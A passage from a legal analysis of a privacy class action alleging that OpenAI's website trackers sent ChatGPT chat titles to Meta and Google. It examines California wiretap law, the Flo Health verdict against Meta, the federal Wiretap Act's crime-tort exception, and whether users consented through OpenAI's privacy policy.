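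During the period at issue, from November 2016 to February 2019, new users had to answer a survey before they could use the app. It began by asking "How can we help you?", and one of the answers was "I want to get pregnant". Flo had built a Meta software development kit (SDK) into the app. An SDK is a package of ready-made code, and this one did for apps roughly what the Meta Pixel does for websites. According to the plaintiffs' expert, Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, each tap on "Next" set off a rapid series of steps:

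1. Flo's code logged the question and the answer under labels such as "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" and "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT".
2. Flo's code then called Meta's code, which recorded the labels along with identifiers for the phone.
3. Meta's code converted the record into Meta's format and sent it to Meta's servers, where Meta could match it to a Facebook profile.

When the survey asked about a user's last period, the SDK sent Meta only whether she knew the date. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025) is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing Meta as recording users' answers about that date. But the SDK also sent the day of the user's cycle as calculated by Flo, from which anyone can work out roughly when her last period began.

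Google and Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. That left Meta facing a single claim under Section 632, brought on behalf of a class of California users. Donato had earlier refused to certify a class for the Section 631 claim. HIPAA Journal reports that jurors had to answer on the verdict form whether users reasonably expected that no one was overhearing or recording them, and whether Meta had everyone's consent. On August 1, 2025, after about three hours of deliberation, all eight jurors found against Meta. In September, Donato refused to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or decertify the class.

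The users then asked for $5,000 per class member (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case*, 2025). Meta disclosed that it was preparing to appeal (Grande, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*, 2025). At a hearing on September 30, the users' lawyer estimated that the class could include 1.6 million claimants. Donato seemed to favor the users' plan but did not rule that day (Bloomberg Law, *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users*, 2025).

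Ten months later the bill was still only "potential", and *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) said it could reach at most $6 billion. The other defendants settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page from Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the users' law firms. Donato said in late October 2026 that he would approve the settlements, as Law360 reported in *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

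Neither the verdict nor Donato's order binds Huff. But Meta raised several arguments that OpenAI is likely to raise too, and Donato's answers to them are the most detailed available.

### A chatbot that keeps every conversation

ChatGPT normally lists a user's past conversations next to the current one, so users who have seen the list have reason to know that OpenAI keeps a record. OpenAI can therefore argue that its users expect their chats to be recorded, which would put those chats within Section 632's exclusion.

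Donato rejected a similar argument from Meta about Flo, whose users knew that the app was storing their answers. The exclusion for expected recording comes at the end of a list that begins with public gatherings and open government proceedings, and he inferred that it covers only situations where no reasonable person could expect confidentiality. In his view, the parties must expect someone outside the conversation to overhear or record it for the exclusion to apply. He also noted that Section 632 exempts an individual whom all the parties know to be listening or recording, and Flo's users did not know about Meta.

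The result seems right, but the reasoning is a little too broad. Section 632 also applies to participants who secretly record their own calls, so it must sometimes matter whether people expect a participant to record. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court wrote that a business does not violate the section if it warns callers at the start that it is recording. One explanation is that callers who stay on the line have consented. Another is that they no longer expect the call to be unrecorded, which would make a participant's recording relevant to whether the call is confidential.

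Couture can win this point with a narrower rule that someone who expects one party to record a conversation doesn't necessarily expect others to record it too. A patient who sees a doctor taking notes does not expect an advertising company to receive a copy. Farley and Saladrigas similarly warn businesses that a standard notice that a telephone call "may be recorded" may not be enough if another company is secretly analyzing the call as it happens.

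The literal text still favors OpenAI. The exclusion refers to communications that "may be overheard or recorded" and does not specify by whom. A judge who applies the rule of lenity as Chhabria did could decide the question on that text alone.

Donato also did not mention the presumption about internet messages when he discussed confidentiality. He cited *Nakai* only for the point that conduct can count as communication. Huff would have to decide whether a chatbot conversation is more like Flo's survey or Nakai's messages. In form it is closer to the messages, since the user types freely and both sides of the conversation remain on the screen. But Nakai was writing to a stranger who could show the chat to anyone. A ChatGPT user is writing to a company's software, and the concern that a recipient might pass the message on is weaker when the recipient is a business that has made promises about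 privacy.

Flo had made unusually direct promises, such as "Third parties will not have access to our survey results" in one version of its policy. If Couture can find a comparable sentence about ChatGPT conversations, she should be able to overcome the presumption fairly easily. Without one, she may have to rely on the nature of the service and the uses OpenAI encouraged, which are weaker grounds for overcoming it.

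### Whether a chat title records the conversation

Unlike a recording of a call, which captures the callers' words, a chat title usually doesn't repeat the user's prompt. Meta made a related objection in the Flo case, arguing that the SDK had captured a separate communication between the app and Meta that only relayed what the user had told the app.

Donato disagreed, relying on *Gruber v. Yelp* (2020), in which a state appeals court held that Section 632 can apply even if the device records only one side of a call. The court reasoned that one person's words can reveal, during the call, how that person interpreted the other's. Donato thought Flo's labels similarly revealed how the app had interpreted a user's choice, even though the user had never seen the phrase "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT".

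This reasoning fits chat titles well. A title such as "Options to Avoid Foreclosure" is OpenAI's software-generated interpretation of what the user asked about. Users can see the title, unlike Flo's hidden labels.

OpenAI's best reply is that a title is more like a secondhand account of a conversation than a recording of it. If Ben hangs up and tells Carol that Ann was asking about foreclosure, Section 632 does not cover what he did, under *Flanagan*. The delay in writing the title, which already hurts Couture under Section 631, supports this reply. Flo's labels, by contrast, corresponded to fixed answers, and Meta's code recorded them almost as soon as the user tapped the screen.

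Timing could matter under Section 632, even though the section doesn't use the words "in transit". A judge who follows *Gruber* would ask whether the title revealed OpenAI's reaction while the conversation was happening. As under Section 631, that is easier to argue when a long answer is still appearing on the screen than when a user reopens an old chat.

### Tracking code as a recording device

Section 632 covers only electronic amplifying and recording devices, so OpenAI can argue that a script is not a device. Section 631 is broader, and in *Ribas* the California Supreme Court called it a mistake to read that section as limited to such devices.

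When Meta argued that "device" means physical equipment, Donato answered that the legislature had not tied CIPA to any particular technology, since it wrote of "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping. He also noted that several other district judges had accepted software as a device. His argument from the legislature's wording is reasonable but not conclusive, because section 632 mentions only devices, and the legislature's separate mention of "techniques" could suggest that it saw a difference between the two.

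His second answer was that even if the statute requires equipment, the user's phone is equipment, and Meta's code ran on it. The same would be true of a laptop running the Meta Pixel in a browser. Bursor & Fisher didn't use this argument in the original complaint's Section 632 count, which names only Meta's and Google's "tracking technology" as devices. The firm listed browsers, computers and servers in the Section 631 count, where those devices were less necessary, and could easily add them to the Section 632 count by amending the complaint.

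### Recording confidential conversations on purpose

The intent requirement is harder to meet than the one Illston applied in *Taylor*. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1969) that a person must intend to record a confidential conversation, not just to switch on a recorder. In the court's example, a birdwatcher who accidentally records two poachers talking while taping birdsong lacks that intent. Knowing "to a substantial certainty" that the device will record a confidential conversation is enough, however.

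The Flo users had strong evidence on this point. A Meta privacy manager admitted that he had known since at least 2016 that the SDK might transmit health information. Flo had used some of the survey data to choose audiences for its own Facebook ads. Meta could block such data but did not restrict health information until several months after the period covered by the lawsuit. Meta pointed out that its contract had forbidden Flo to send health data, but Donato held that the jury could give more weight to what Meta did.

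Couture has nothing comparable yet. Flo's developers had chosen labels for each answer, whereas the Pixel collects page titles by default on every kind of website. Meta and Google could argue that, like the birdwatcher, they wanted something harmless and captured a private conversation by accident. That argument weakens the longer they kept receiving titles from a website they must have known was a chatbot. Internal documents would probably decide the question, as they did in the Flo case.

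### A claim against OpenAI for Meta's and Google's recordings

Even if Couture proves all of this, she will have proved it only about Meta and Google. The Section 632 count in the original complaint alleges that they "eavesdropped and/or recorded" the chats, but not that OpenAI did. Unlike Section 631, Section 632 has no clause that makes a party liable for helping someone else violate it.

OpenAI can argue that the omission was deliberate, because the legislature included a clause about helping in Section 631 but not in Section 632. Section 637.2, which allows private lawsuits, also refers to an action against "the person who committed the violation". The Flo case doesn't help Couture here, because the class brought its Section 632 claim only against Meta and Google. Flo, which was in OpenAI's position as the company that had installed Meta's code, was sued on other grounds, including contract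 and intrusion upon seclusion.

Couture could answer that Section 632 doesn't need its own helping clause, because section 31 of the Penal Code treats anyone who aids a crime as having committed it. OpenAI would reply that this reading makes the helping clause in Section 631 largely unnecessary. If Couture relies on ordinary accomplice law, she probably also has to meet its requirements, including the strict *Beeman* rule on knowledge and intent. The original complaint doesn't show that OpenAI knew Meta or Google meant to record confidential chats.

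The other answer is that OpenAI used the device itself. Meta argued in the Flo case that Flo was the real user of the SDK, since Flo had put it in the app and controlled what data it sent. Donato held that the jury could find that Meta had used it, but the statute doesn't limit a device to one user. Meta's argument would work well against OpenAI, which allegedly chose to install the tracking code on its own website. Couture would still have to prove that OpenAI intended to record confidential conversations, or was substantially certain that it would.

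Couture's lawyers have already made most of the allegation they need for the Section 632 count in the original complaint's privacy count. There, they accuse OpenAI of "using the Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics to record" and pass on confidential communications. If they repeated this in the Section 632 count, OpenAI would have a harder time getting that count dismissed for accusing the wrong party.

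## The federal claim and the crime-tort exception

Section 632, the basis of Couture's third count, doesn't mention people who help someone else record a conversation. Her first count, under ECPA, seems to fill that gap because the federal act forbids a person to "procure" an interception by someone else. The first count also covers users in every state. But OpenAI's consent to Meta's and Google's code will probably defeat it unless the crime-tort exception applies.

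### Interception, disclosure and use

Bursor & Fisher accuse OpenAI of violating three paragraphs of 18 U.S.C. section 2511(1):

- Paragraph (a) forbids intentionally intercepting an electronic communication, trying to intercept one, or procuring someone else to do so.
- Paragraph (c) forbids intentionally disclosing the contents of a communication if the person knows, or has reason to know, that they came from an unlawful interception.
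- Paragraph (d) forbids intentionally using such contents with the same knowledge.

Section 2520(a) is the provision that lets people sue.

Paragraphs (c) and (d) both require a prior unlawful interception, so the whole count depends on paragraph (a). It also depends on whether a chat title counts as "contents" and whether Meta and Google acquired it in transit.

Plaintiffs can accuse OpenAI of intercepting messages that users sent to it because "intercept" in the federal Wiretap Act means little more than "acquire." Judge Steven Seeger of the federal district court in Chicago explained this in *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health* (2026), a case about the Meta Pixel in a hospital system's patient portal. Someone who answers the telephone and hears the caller has, in that sense, intercepted the call, so Congress needed an exception for participants.

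### What OpenAI's consent covers

That exception, in section 2511(2)(d), has two parts. A party to a communication may intercept it, and so may an outsider who has one party's prior consent. OpenAI can use the first part to defend its own receipt of users' chats and the second to defend what Meta and Google received.

Meta and Google can't easily claim to be parties to the communications, because the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument from Facebook in the *Internet Tracking Litigation*. The court sided with the First and Seventh Circuits against the Third. It reasoned that if secretly duplicating a message made whoever received the copy a party, the party exception would permit the most common kinds of intrusion.

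This ruling helps Couture less on the federal count than on the California ones, because OpenAI's permission can still protect an outsider.

Couture could argue that OpenAI agreed to analytics but not to the collection of chat titles. In *In re Pharmatrak* (2003), drug companies hired a firm to measure traffic on their websites and made clear that they did not want it to collect personal information. The First Circuit held that the companies had not consented to the collection of that information by buying the service. If OpenAI was similarly unaware that the trackers collected titles, its consent may not have covered them. But that argument would undercut any claim that OpenAI intentionally procured the interception, since it can hardly have done so without knowing about it.

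OpenAI may be able to raise its consent before discovery. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), Judge Lindsay Jenkins, who sits on the same court as Seeger, considered the federal act's exceptions on a motion to dismiss because the complaint contained the relevant facts. Couture's complaint says that OpenAI "chose to include" the Pixel on its website, which is most of what the company needs to show consent.

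### A wrong beyond the recording

Section 2511(2)(d)'s protection does not apply if someone intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". The leading Ninth Circuit case on those words is *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999). An ABC reporter took a job at a company selling psychic readings by telephone, where she secretly filmed her coworkers. Some of them sued under the federal act.

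They lost because ABC had made the recording for a news story, which was a lawful purpose. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the filming itself might have invaded their privacy under state law, but the exception depended on what ABC meant to do with the recording. It would have applied if ABC had made the recording to help it commit a further wrong, such as blackmail. In the same year, the California Supreme Court held in *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* that another of the coworkers could sue for intrusion under California law. The same undercover filming could therefore be a tort in California without violating the federal act.

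The Ninth Circuit repeated in *Planned Parenthood v. Newman* (2022) that the criminal or tortious purpose must be separate from the recording. It overturned a federal wiretap verdict against activists who had secretly recorded abortion providers. Both rulings bind Huff. OpenAI can argue that it sent chat titles to Meta to measure its marketing, not to commit a further wrong, even if sending them invaded users' privacy.

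Some judges have gone further and ruled out the exception whenever the defendant wanted to make money. *Sussman* doesn't support that very well. The case concerned journalism, and the court's own example of a purpose the exception covers was blackmail, which is usually done for money. In *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), a judge in Northern California wrote that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive", according to the National Law Review. OpenAI's better argument is that measuring advertisements isn't a tort, whether or not it makes money.

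### User profiles as a further wrong

Couture responds to *Sussman* by arguing that Meta and Google made further use of the data after they received it. Her lawyers quote a 2021 ruling in *Brown v. Google*, the case about private browsing modes. The judge held that associating the users' data with "preexisting user profiles" was a further use that satisfied the exception, because it violated CIPA and invaded the users' privacy.

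Suppose a ChatGPT user has a conversation titled "Filing for Divorce". The alleged interception is Meta's receipt of that title along with the user's Facebook ID. Meta then adds an interest in divorce to its profile of the user and lets advertisers use that interest to target them. Under *Brown*, adding to the profile is a separate act from the interception, so Meta had a wrongful purpose if it collected the title in order to add to the profile.

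It is hard to explain why building the profile is a tort in its own right. Intrusion upon seclusion mainly concerns obtaining private information, and that wrong is arguably complete once Meta has the title. In the *Internet Tracking Litigation*, the Ninth Circuit treated Facebook's alleged compiling of detailed profiles as part of what made its tracking intrusive. That helps Couture show a tort, but it makes the profile look less separate from the interception.

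The California Constitution may be a better basis for her argument. Its right to privacy also covers the misuse and spread of private information, and Bursor & Fisher assert that interest in the fourth count. A company that obtained information lawfully could still violate the right by misusing the information later.

### Whether a CIPA violation can be the crime

Bursor & Fisher name CIPA as one of the laws the interception was meant to violate, but don't say which part.

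Relying on the reading clause of Section 631 would make the argument circular, because reading a message in transit without everyone's consent is essentially the same conduct as the federal interception. Seeger wrote in *Stein* that there is "no double dipping". Section 632 has the same problem, since it forbids the recording itself. If either provision could serve as the crime, nearly every secret recording in California would violate federal law, and the federal rule that one party's consent is enough would have little effect there.

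Section 631's clause on using intercepted information is more promising. If Meta reads a title and later uses it to choose an advertisement, it commits two offenses under California law, and the second is separate from the interception. This reasoning is not circular, because California's consent rule, not ECPA, determines whether Meta violated Section 631.

Under this version, Couture would first have to prove that Meta or Google violated the reading clause, including that they read the title in transit, which her federal count would not otherwise require. OpenAI could also object that people usually intercept messages to use what they learn, so this theory would weaken the one-party rule almost as much as the circular theory would.

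Hospital cases are easier for plaintiffs because a separate federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), makes it a crime to knowingly disclose patients' identifiable health information without permission. WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's survey of these rulings, found that results depended partly on whether the complaint identified "a concrete legal violation rather than generalized commercial aims". HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers and their contractors, and generally doesn't cover what a member of the public tells ChatGPT.

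Plaintiffs have also relied on violations of laws outside medicine. In June 2026, an Illinois federal judge let a wiretap claim proceed against Index Exchange, an advertising technology company. MediaPost's *Index Exchange Must Face Wiretap Suit, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the company allegedly sent the Chinese retailer Temu information about a person's activity on BibleGateway.com. Law360's *Ad Seller Can't Shake Wiretap Suit Over Temu Data Transfers* identifies the separate violation alleged as a breach of a Justice Department regulation that restricts bulk transfers of data to foreign adversaries. Couture's original complaint identifies no comparable rule that OpenAI broke by sending chat titles to American companies.

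### Intending an act or intending to break the law

Judges also disagree about what a defendant must intend. Edward-Elmhurst Health, the hospital system in *Stein*, said it had shared patients' data with Facebook for marketing, a lawful purpose. Seeger answered that the words "criminal or tortious" describe the act, not the purpose, so the hospital only had to intend an act that was in fact unlawful for the exception to apply.

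His reading of the grammar is persuasive, but his other comparison is weaker. He pointed out that a driver who loses track of his speed while listening to the Rolling Stones can still get a ticket. But the exception requires a purpose, which speeding does not, and someone who drifts up to 100 miles per hour isn't driving for the purpose of going that fast.

Other courts require a defendant to have an unlawful aim. Inside Class Actions' *Another Federal Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Premised on Crime Tort Exception* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts judge endorsed a "heightened intent requirement" in *Progin v. UMass Memorial Health Care*, three days after Seeger's ruling. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Tracking Pixel Lawsuit Wave Hits Illinois* (2026) finds a similar principle in two Seventh Circuit cases from the 1990s, *Thomas v. Pearl* and *Desnick v. American Broadcasting*. Seeger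 thought the Seventh Circuit had "barely waded into the issue".

*Sussman* binds Huff, so she can't choose freely between these readings. But *Sussman* leaves some room for Seeger's view, because it equated the purpose of an interception with the intended use of what was intercepted. If OpenAI meant Meta to add chat topics to people's profiles, and doing so is a tort, Couture can argue that it doesn't matter whether OpenAI knew the law.

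Even under Seeger's reading, OpenAI must have intended the act. *Sweat v. Houston Methodist Hospital* (2025), a Texas case that reached summary judgment, shows how the intent requirement can defeat a claim. The hospital argued that it hadn't known it was disclosing identifiable health information through the Pixel. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the judge ruled for the hospital because the evidence didn't show that it had acted with the purpose of violating HIPAA. If OpenAI's employees never realized that the trackers were collecting chat titles, Couture would find it very hard to prove that they meant to disclose the titles.

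### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

*Multi-Court Split on Website Tracking Federal Wiretapping Claims Creates Compliance Confusion*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, collects recent rulings on each side. The table below shows most of them and *Sweat*.

| Case and court | Date | Defendant | Result on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lakes v. Ubisoft*, N.D. California | April 2025 | Video game company | Did not apply: better advertising and more revenue are not tortious purposes |
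| *Sweat v. Houston Methodist*, S.D. Texas | September 2025 | Hospital | Did not apply: no evidence of an unlawful purpose |
| *Semien v. PubMatic*, N.D. California | January 27, 2026 | Advertising technology company | Could apply: building profiles may be an invasion of privacy |
| *Krzyzek v. OpenX*, N.D. California | January 27, 2026 | Data broker | Could apply, for a similar reason |
| *Zocco v. Nelnet*, N.D. California | January 29, 2026 | Student loan company | Did not apply: a crime or tort must be a primary or determining purpose |
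| *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst*, N.D. Illinois | March 3, 2026 | Hospital system | Could apply: the act must be unlawful, not the purpose |
| *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*, W.D. Washington | March 4, 2026 | Health care provider | Did not apply: the complaint lacked facts showing a separate unlawful aim |
| *Garcia v. Truist*, C.D. California | March 25, 2026 | Bank | Could apply: the bank allegedly used the tracker to collect and disclose sensitive data |

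Judges in the same California district reached opposite results within two days of each other. Courts issued seven decisions on the exception in January 2026, according to LexBlog, as plaintiffs who had mostly used the theory in cases about patient portals extended it to other kinds of websites.

The disagreement is partly about the law, but the defendants also differ. Plaintiffs accused PubMatic and OpenX of collecting the data and building the profiles themselves, while Ubisoft and Nelnet ran websites that used other companies' trackers. OpenAI is more like Ubisoft and Nelnet. *Garcia* is the recent ruling that helps Couture most, because Truist also ran a website and wasn't a health care company. The judge required a purpose that was independent of the interception and existed when it happened, but found that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged one.

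The wording of the *Couture* complaint is also a problem. In *Nichols*, the judge wanted concrete facts showing the misuse of protected information, and in another 2025 case, *Doe 1 v. Chestnut Health Systems*, a court dismissed a complaint that only recited a criminal or tortious purpose. Most of what the *Couture* complaint says about OpenAI's purpose is a similar recital. The supporting facts come from other parts of the complaint, which describe how Meta and Google target advertisements.

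The Seventh Circuit may provide the clearest guidance. Seeger didn't think *Stein* was a close case, but he acknowledged that courts were "all over the map" and asked the appeals court to decide whether the exception can apply to a defendant with a lawful purpose. In May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief arguing that the exception requires an unlawful act beyond the interception. Seeger had already accepted that principle, so part of the dispute is probably whether sending data to Facebook counts as a separate act. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief arguing that disclosing portal data in violation of HIPAA was enough. The Seventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, and its decision would not bind Huff.

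The Fifth Circuit has revived a suit against the eyeglass retailer Eyemart Express, whose website allegedly shared customers' health information with Meta. A Texas judge had dismissed it because he thought HIPAA did not protect the information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eyemart Meets Doubtful Panel Over Meta Health Info Sharing Win* (2026). Law360's *5th Circ. Revives Facebook Users' Eyemart Wiretap Suit* reports that the appeals court found he had read HIPAA's definition too narrowly. The ruling helps people suing health companies but does little for Couture, whose federal count doesn't rely on HIPAA.

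The Ninth Circuit has not settled whether building profiles satisfies the exception. *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime Tort Exception*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, advises companies to assume their risk is higher until the court does.

### Whose purpose counts

The exception doesn't specify whose purpose matters, although it most naturally refers to the purpose of whoever intercepts the message. In *Brown*, Google intercepted the messages, built the profiles and was the defendant, but in Couture's case these roles may belong to different companies.

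If Meta and Google intercepted the chats, *Brown* fits fairly well. They allegedly wanted the titles for their advertising profiles, and if that purpose was tortious, OpenAI's consent would not protect them. But Couture hasn't sued them, so she would have to show that OpenAI is liable for procuring what they did.

If OpenAI was the interceptor, Couture can sue it directly, but OpenAI's own purpose must have been wrongful. OpenAI acquired users' prompts to answer them. When the browser later sent a chat's title to Meta, OpenAI learned nothing new about the chat, so it is hard to describe that step as an interception by OpenAI.

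Couture's best argument is that OpenAI shared Meta's purpose. A company that uses the Pixel to advertise to its past visitors needs Meta to match those visitors to their Meta accounts, so OpenAI may have wanted the matching rather than merely tolerated it. But OpenAI could have wanted Meta to know who had visited ChatGPT.com without wanting it to know what they had discussed. OpenAI's tracker settings and advertising campaigns would be important evidence of what it wanted.

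Bursor & Fisher also cite two 2024 rulings, *R.C. v. Walgreen* and *Marden v. LMND Medical Group*, in which the defendants ran the websites, as OpenAI does. These rulings are more useful than *Brown* for deciding whose purpose counts. But the defendants were a pharmacy chain and an online medical practice, so sharing their customers' information was more obviously wrongful than sharing a chat title about football.

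### *Lisota* and the ordinary course of business

Megan Lisota called her dental clinic several times over two years to ask about appointments. Heartland Dental, which handles administrative work for the clinic, had hired RingCentral for its telephone system. RingCentral's AI transcribed calls as they happened, summarized them and analyzed callers' tone of voice. Lisota said nobody had told her this, and she sued both companies only under the federal act.

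Jenkins dismissed the case on January 13, 2026, on a ground other than the crime-tort exception. The act's definition of an intercepting device excludes equipment that "a provider of wire or electronic communication service" uses in the ordinary course of its business. Some judges apply this exclusion to anything a provider does for a legitimate business purpose, while others require the interception to be connected to the service the provider offers. Jenkins found that RingCentral met even the stricter test because it sold an "AI-powered" telephone system that could not work without listening to calls. She considered its use of calls to improve its AI incidental to that service.

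Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* that Jenkins dismissed the case a second time on July 24, after Lisota tried again. The ruling is a useful precedent for companies that use AI to listen to calls as part of their product. OpenAI could cite it if anyone sued over how its own models process chats or write titles.

It is much less useful for defending the trackers. ChatGPT can answer questions without sending their topics to Meta. Jenkins herself distinguished RingCentral from Google and Facebook, which had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertisements. In one of those cases, Google had argued that advertising paid for Gmail, but Jenkins thought that funding a service was more clearly separate from providing it than maintenance or improvement was. Farley and Saladrigas also treat this distinction as a limit on the ruling.

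OpenAI would also have to show that the company that did the intercepting was a communication service provider. That is easier to show for a telephone company than for a website with a tracker. Manatt's *Federal Wiretap Act* describes a case in which a court found that a hospital was not one because it merely licensed the software for its patient portal.

### Suing a company for procuring an interception

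Jenkins held that Heartland could not be liable for procuring an unlawful interception because RingCentral had not committed one. Procuring an interception is a crime under section 2511(1)(a), but Couture may not be able to sue for it as a private person, even if she proves that Meta or Google broke the law.

Section 2520(a) originally allowed suits against anyone who intercepted, disclosed or used a communication, or who procured someone else to do so. Congress removed the words about procuring when it rewrote the provision in 1986. A person whose communication is "intercepted, disclosed, or intentionally used" may now sue the person or entity that "engaged in that violation".

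The Fifth Circuit concluded in *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000) that this change ended civil liability for procurement. The judge in *Nichols* agreed in March 2026, holding that the act "does not allow secondary liability" for procurement, in the words of Inside Class Actions' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*. The Ninth Circuit has not decided the question. But in *Freeman v. DirecTV* (2006) it refused to allow suits for aiding a violation of the Stored Communications Act, another part of ECPA, because Congress hadn't clearly provided for them. Huff would probably find that reasoning hard to avoid.

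Couture can answer that a company that procures an interception has itself violated section 2511 and therefore "engaged in that violation". Some judges have assumed this, including Judge Jenkins, who described the act as imposing civil liability on people who procure interceptions, though she had no reason to examine the point. The argument is reasonable, but it gives no effect to Congress's removal of the words.

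The claims for disclosure and use would avoid the problem by making OpenAI liable for its own acts, but both apply only to information that came from an unlawful interception. OpenAI received the chats from its users and generated the titles itself. Unless its receipt of the chats was unlawful, it was sharing lawfully obtained information, and any unlawful interception happened only when Meta or Google received the titles.

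Without the ECPA count, the case could stay in federal court as a large class action, but users outside California would have only the fourth count.

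## Whether users consented

OpenAI's main defense against all four counts is that Couture agreed to the trackers. OpenAI's own agreement to them can defeat only the federal count. In its August motion, quoted by MediaPost, OpenAI argues that she accepted terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". The company also argues, according to MLex, that by using Facebook and Google, which she admits doing, she accepted those companies' data practices.

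If Couture consented, the California counts fail because everyone in the conversation would have agreed. The federal count would probably fail too, even under the crime-tort exception, because Meta's use of a chat title is hard to call a tort if the user agreed to it.

Consent to a wiretap doesn't require a contract. A caller who hears that the other side is recording and keeps talking has consented. But OpenAI has to show that Couture had fair notice of its documents, that an ordinary user would have understood from them what Meta and Google would receive, and that she agreed before the data left her browser. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a suit over data from the Chrome browser, the Ninth Circuit put the burden of proving consent on Google.

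### What OpenAI told users, and when

OpenAI changed its wording during the period the lawsuit covers. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated June 27, 2025, includes disclosures for US residents, and the US version at the time probably had much the same wording. OpenAI counted prompts as "Personal Data" and wrote that it might disclose such data to "vendors and service providers", including "web analytics services". These companies were to follow OpenAI's instructions and handle the data "only in the course of performing their duties to us". OpenAI also told US residents that it did not process their data for "targeted advertising", as state privacy laws define the term.

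In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads inside ChatGPT. Wigington Intelligence's blog post *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* quotes a passage added that month about information OpenAI may receive from advertisers.

On April 30, OpenAI added "marketing partners" to the list of recipients, a change that matters more to Couture. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) quotes the new text, under which OpenAI shares "limited information" with partners "who are not service providers" to promote its products on other companies' sites and apps. In the new text, OpenAI also acknowledged that some state laws call this targeted advertising and told users how to opt out. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) of May 18 keeps this wording.

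| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27, 2025 | OpenAI's policy covers vendors and service providers and denies targeted advertising |
| January 1, 2026 | New terms of use take effect |
| February 9, 2026 | OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT |
| April 28, 2026 | Couture's lawyers record chat titles going to Meta and Google |
| April 30, 2026 | OpenAI adds marketing partners and an opt-out to its policy |
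| May 13, 2026 | Couture sues |

These dates are a problem for OpenAI because Couture's lawyers made their recordings two days before the company told users about marketing partners. The best-documented disclosure of user data in the case therefore happened under the older wording.

### Whether users had fair notice of the terms

Courts are more willing to enforce online terms when a website makes them hard to miss. At one extreme, the site puts a link at the bottom of the page and treats browsing as acceptance. At the other, the visitor has to scroll through the full text and click "I agree". Many sites fall in between, telling users that they accept the terms by signing up.

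Under *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a Ninth Circuit decision, a website that relies on that middle approach must give reasonably conspicuous notice, and the user must clearly show agreement. The court applied this test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to fitness classes through three screens, each with a link to ClassPass's terms. The majority found the notice on the first screen too inconspicuous. On the second screen, the notice began "By signing up", but the button was marked "Continue". On the third, ClassPass wrote "I agree" without tying those words to any particular click. Chabolla therefore wasn't bound by the terms, so ClassPass could not force her into arbitration. Judge Bybee, who wrote the separate opinion in *Gutierrez*, dissented because he thought the ruling would leave websites unsure which notices were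 good enough.

ChatGPT's notice is better worded than ClassPass's because it identifies exactly what a user does to accept the terms. According to Class Action's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a post about the Lim suit on a blog of the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the homepage notice reads, "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms". The Ninth Circuit enforced a similar notice in *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros.* (2024), where players of a mobile game agreed to the terms by tapping "Play".

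The placement of ChatGPT's notice is more doubtful. It appears at the bottom of the page, and the blog post argues that it is no better than a link that visitors never have to see, because someone could send a message without looking there. That may be too pessimistic, since ChatGPT's homepage has little on it besides the message box, and a short line of text is easier to notice there than on a crowded shopping site.

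Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports on an August 2026 ruling against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. xAI had tried to move a user's proposed privacy class action from California to Texas under a clause in its terms. The judge refused because neither the sign-up screens nor the chat screens gave reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms. The ruling is a warning for OpenAI because it shows that a judge may view a chatbot's screens as skeptically as the Ninth Circuit viewed ClassPass's. But it doesn't bind Huff, and small differences in layout can change the result.

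OpenAI may have better evidence of consent from when Couture signed up. In its July motion, it argued that she accepted the privacy policy when she created an account and entered prompts, according to Shopifreaks. OpenAI would need to show which screens she saw and when, and a screenshot of today's homepage wouldn't prove what she saw when she opened her account.

The homepage notice asks users to agree to the terms, but only to confirm that they "have read" the privacy policy, which is where OpenAI describes sharing prompts with vendors. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms". Couture can therefore argue that even a user bound by the terms never agreed to the policy. OpenAI would answer that consent to an interception requires notice, not a contract. That is right, but the company would still need to prove that users had real notice of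 the policy, and few people who send a message to ChatGPT have read it.

### Whether the policy described this practice

*Calhoun* is the most important precedent on what companies must tell users in a privacy policy. The plaintiffs used Chrome without synchronizing it with their Google accounts. In a notice about Chrome, Google had said the browser wouldn't send Google their stored personal information unless they turned synchronization on. But Google disclosed in its general privacy policy that it collected data from websites that use its services.

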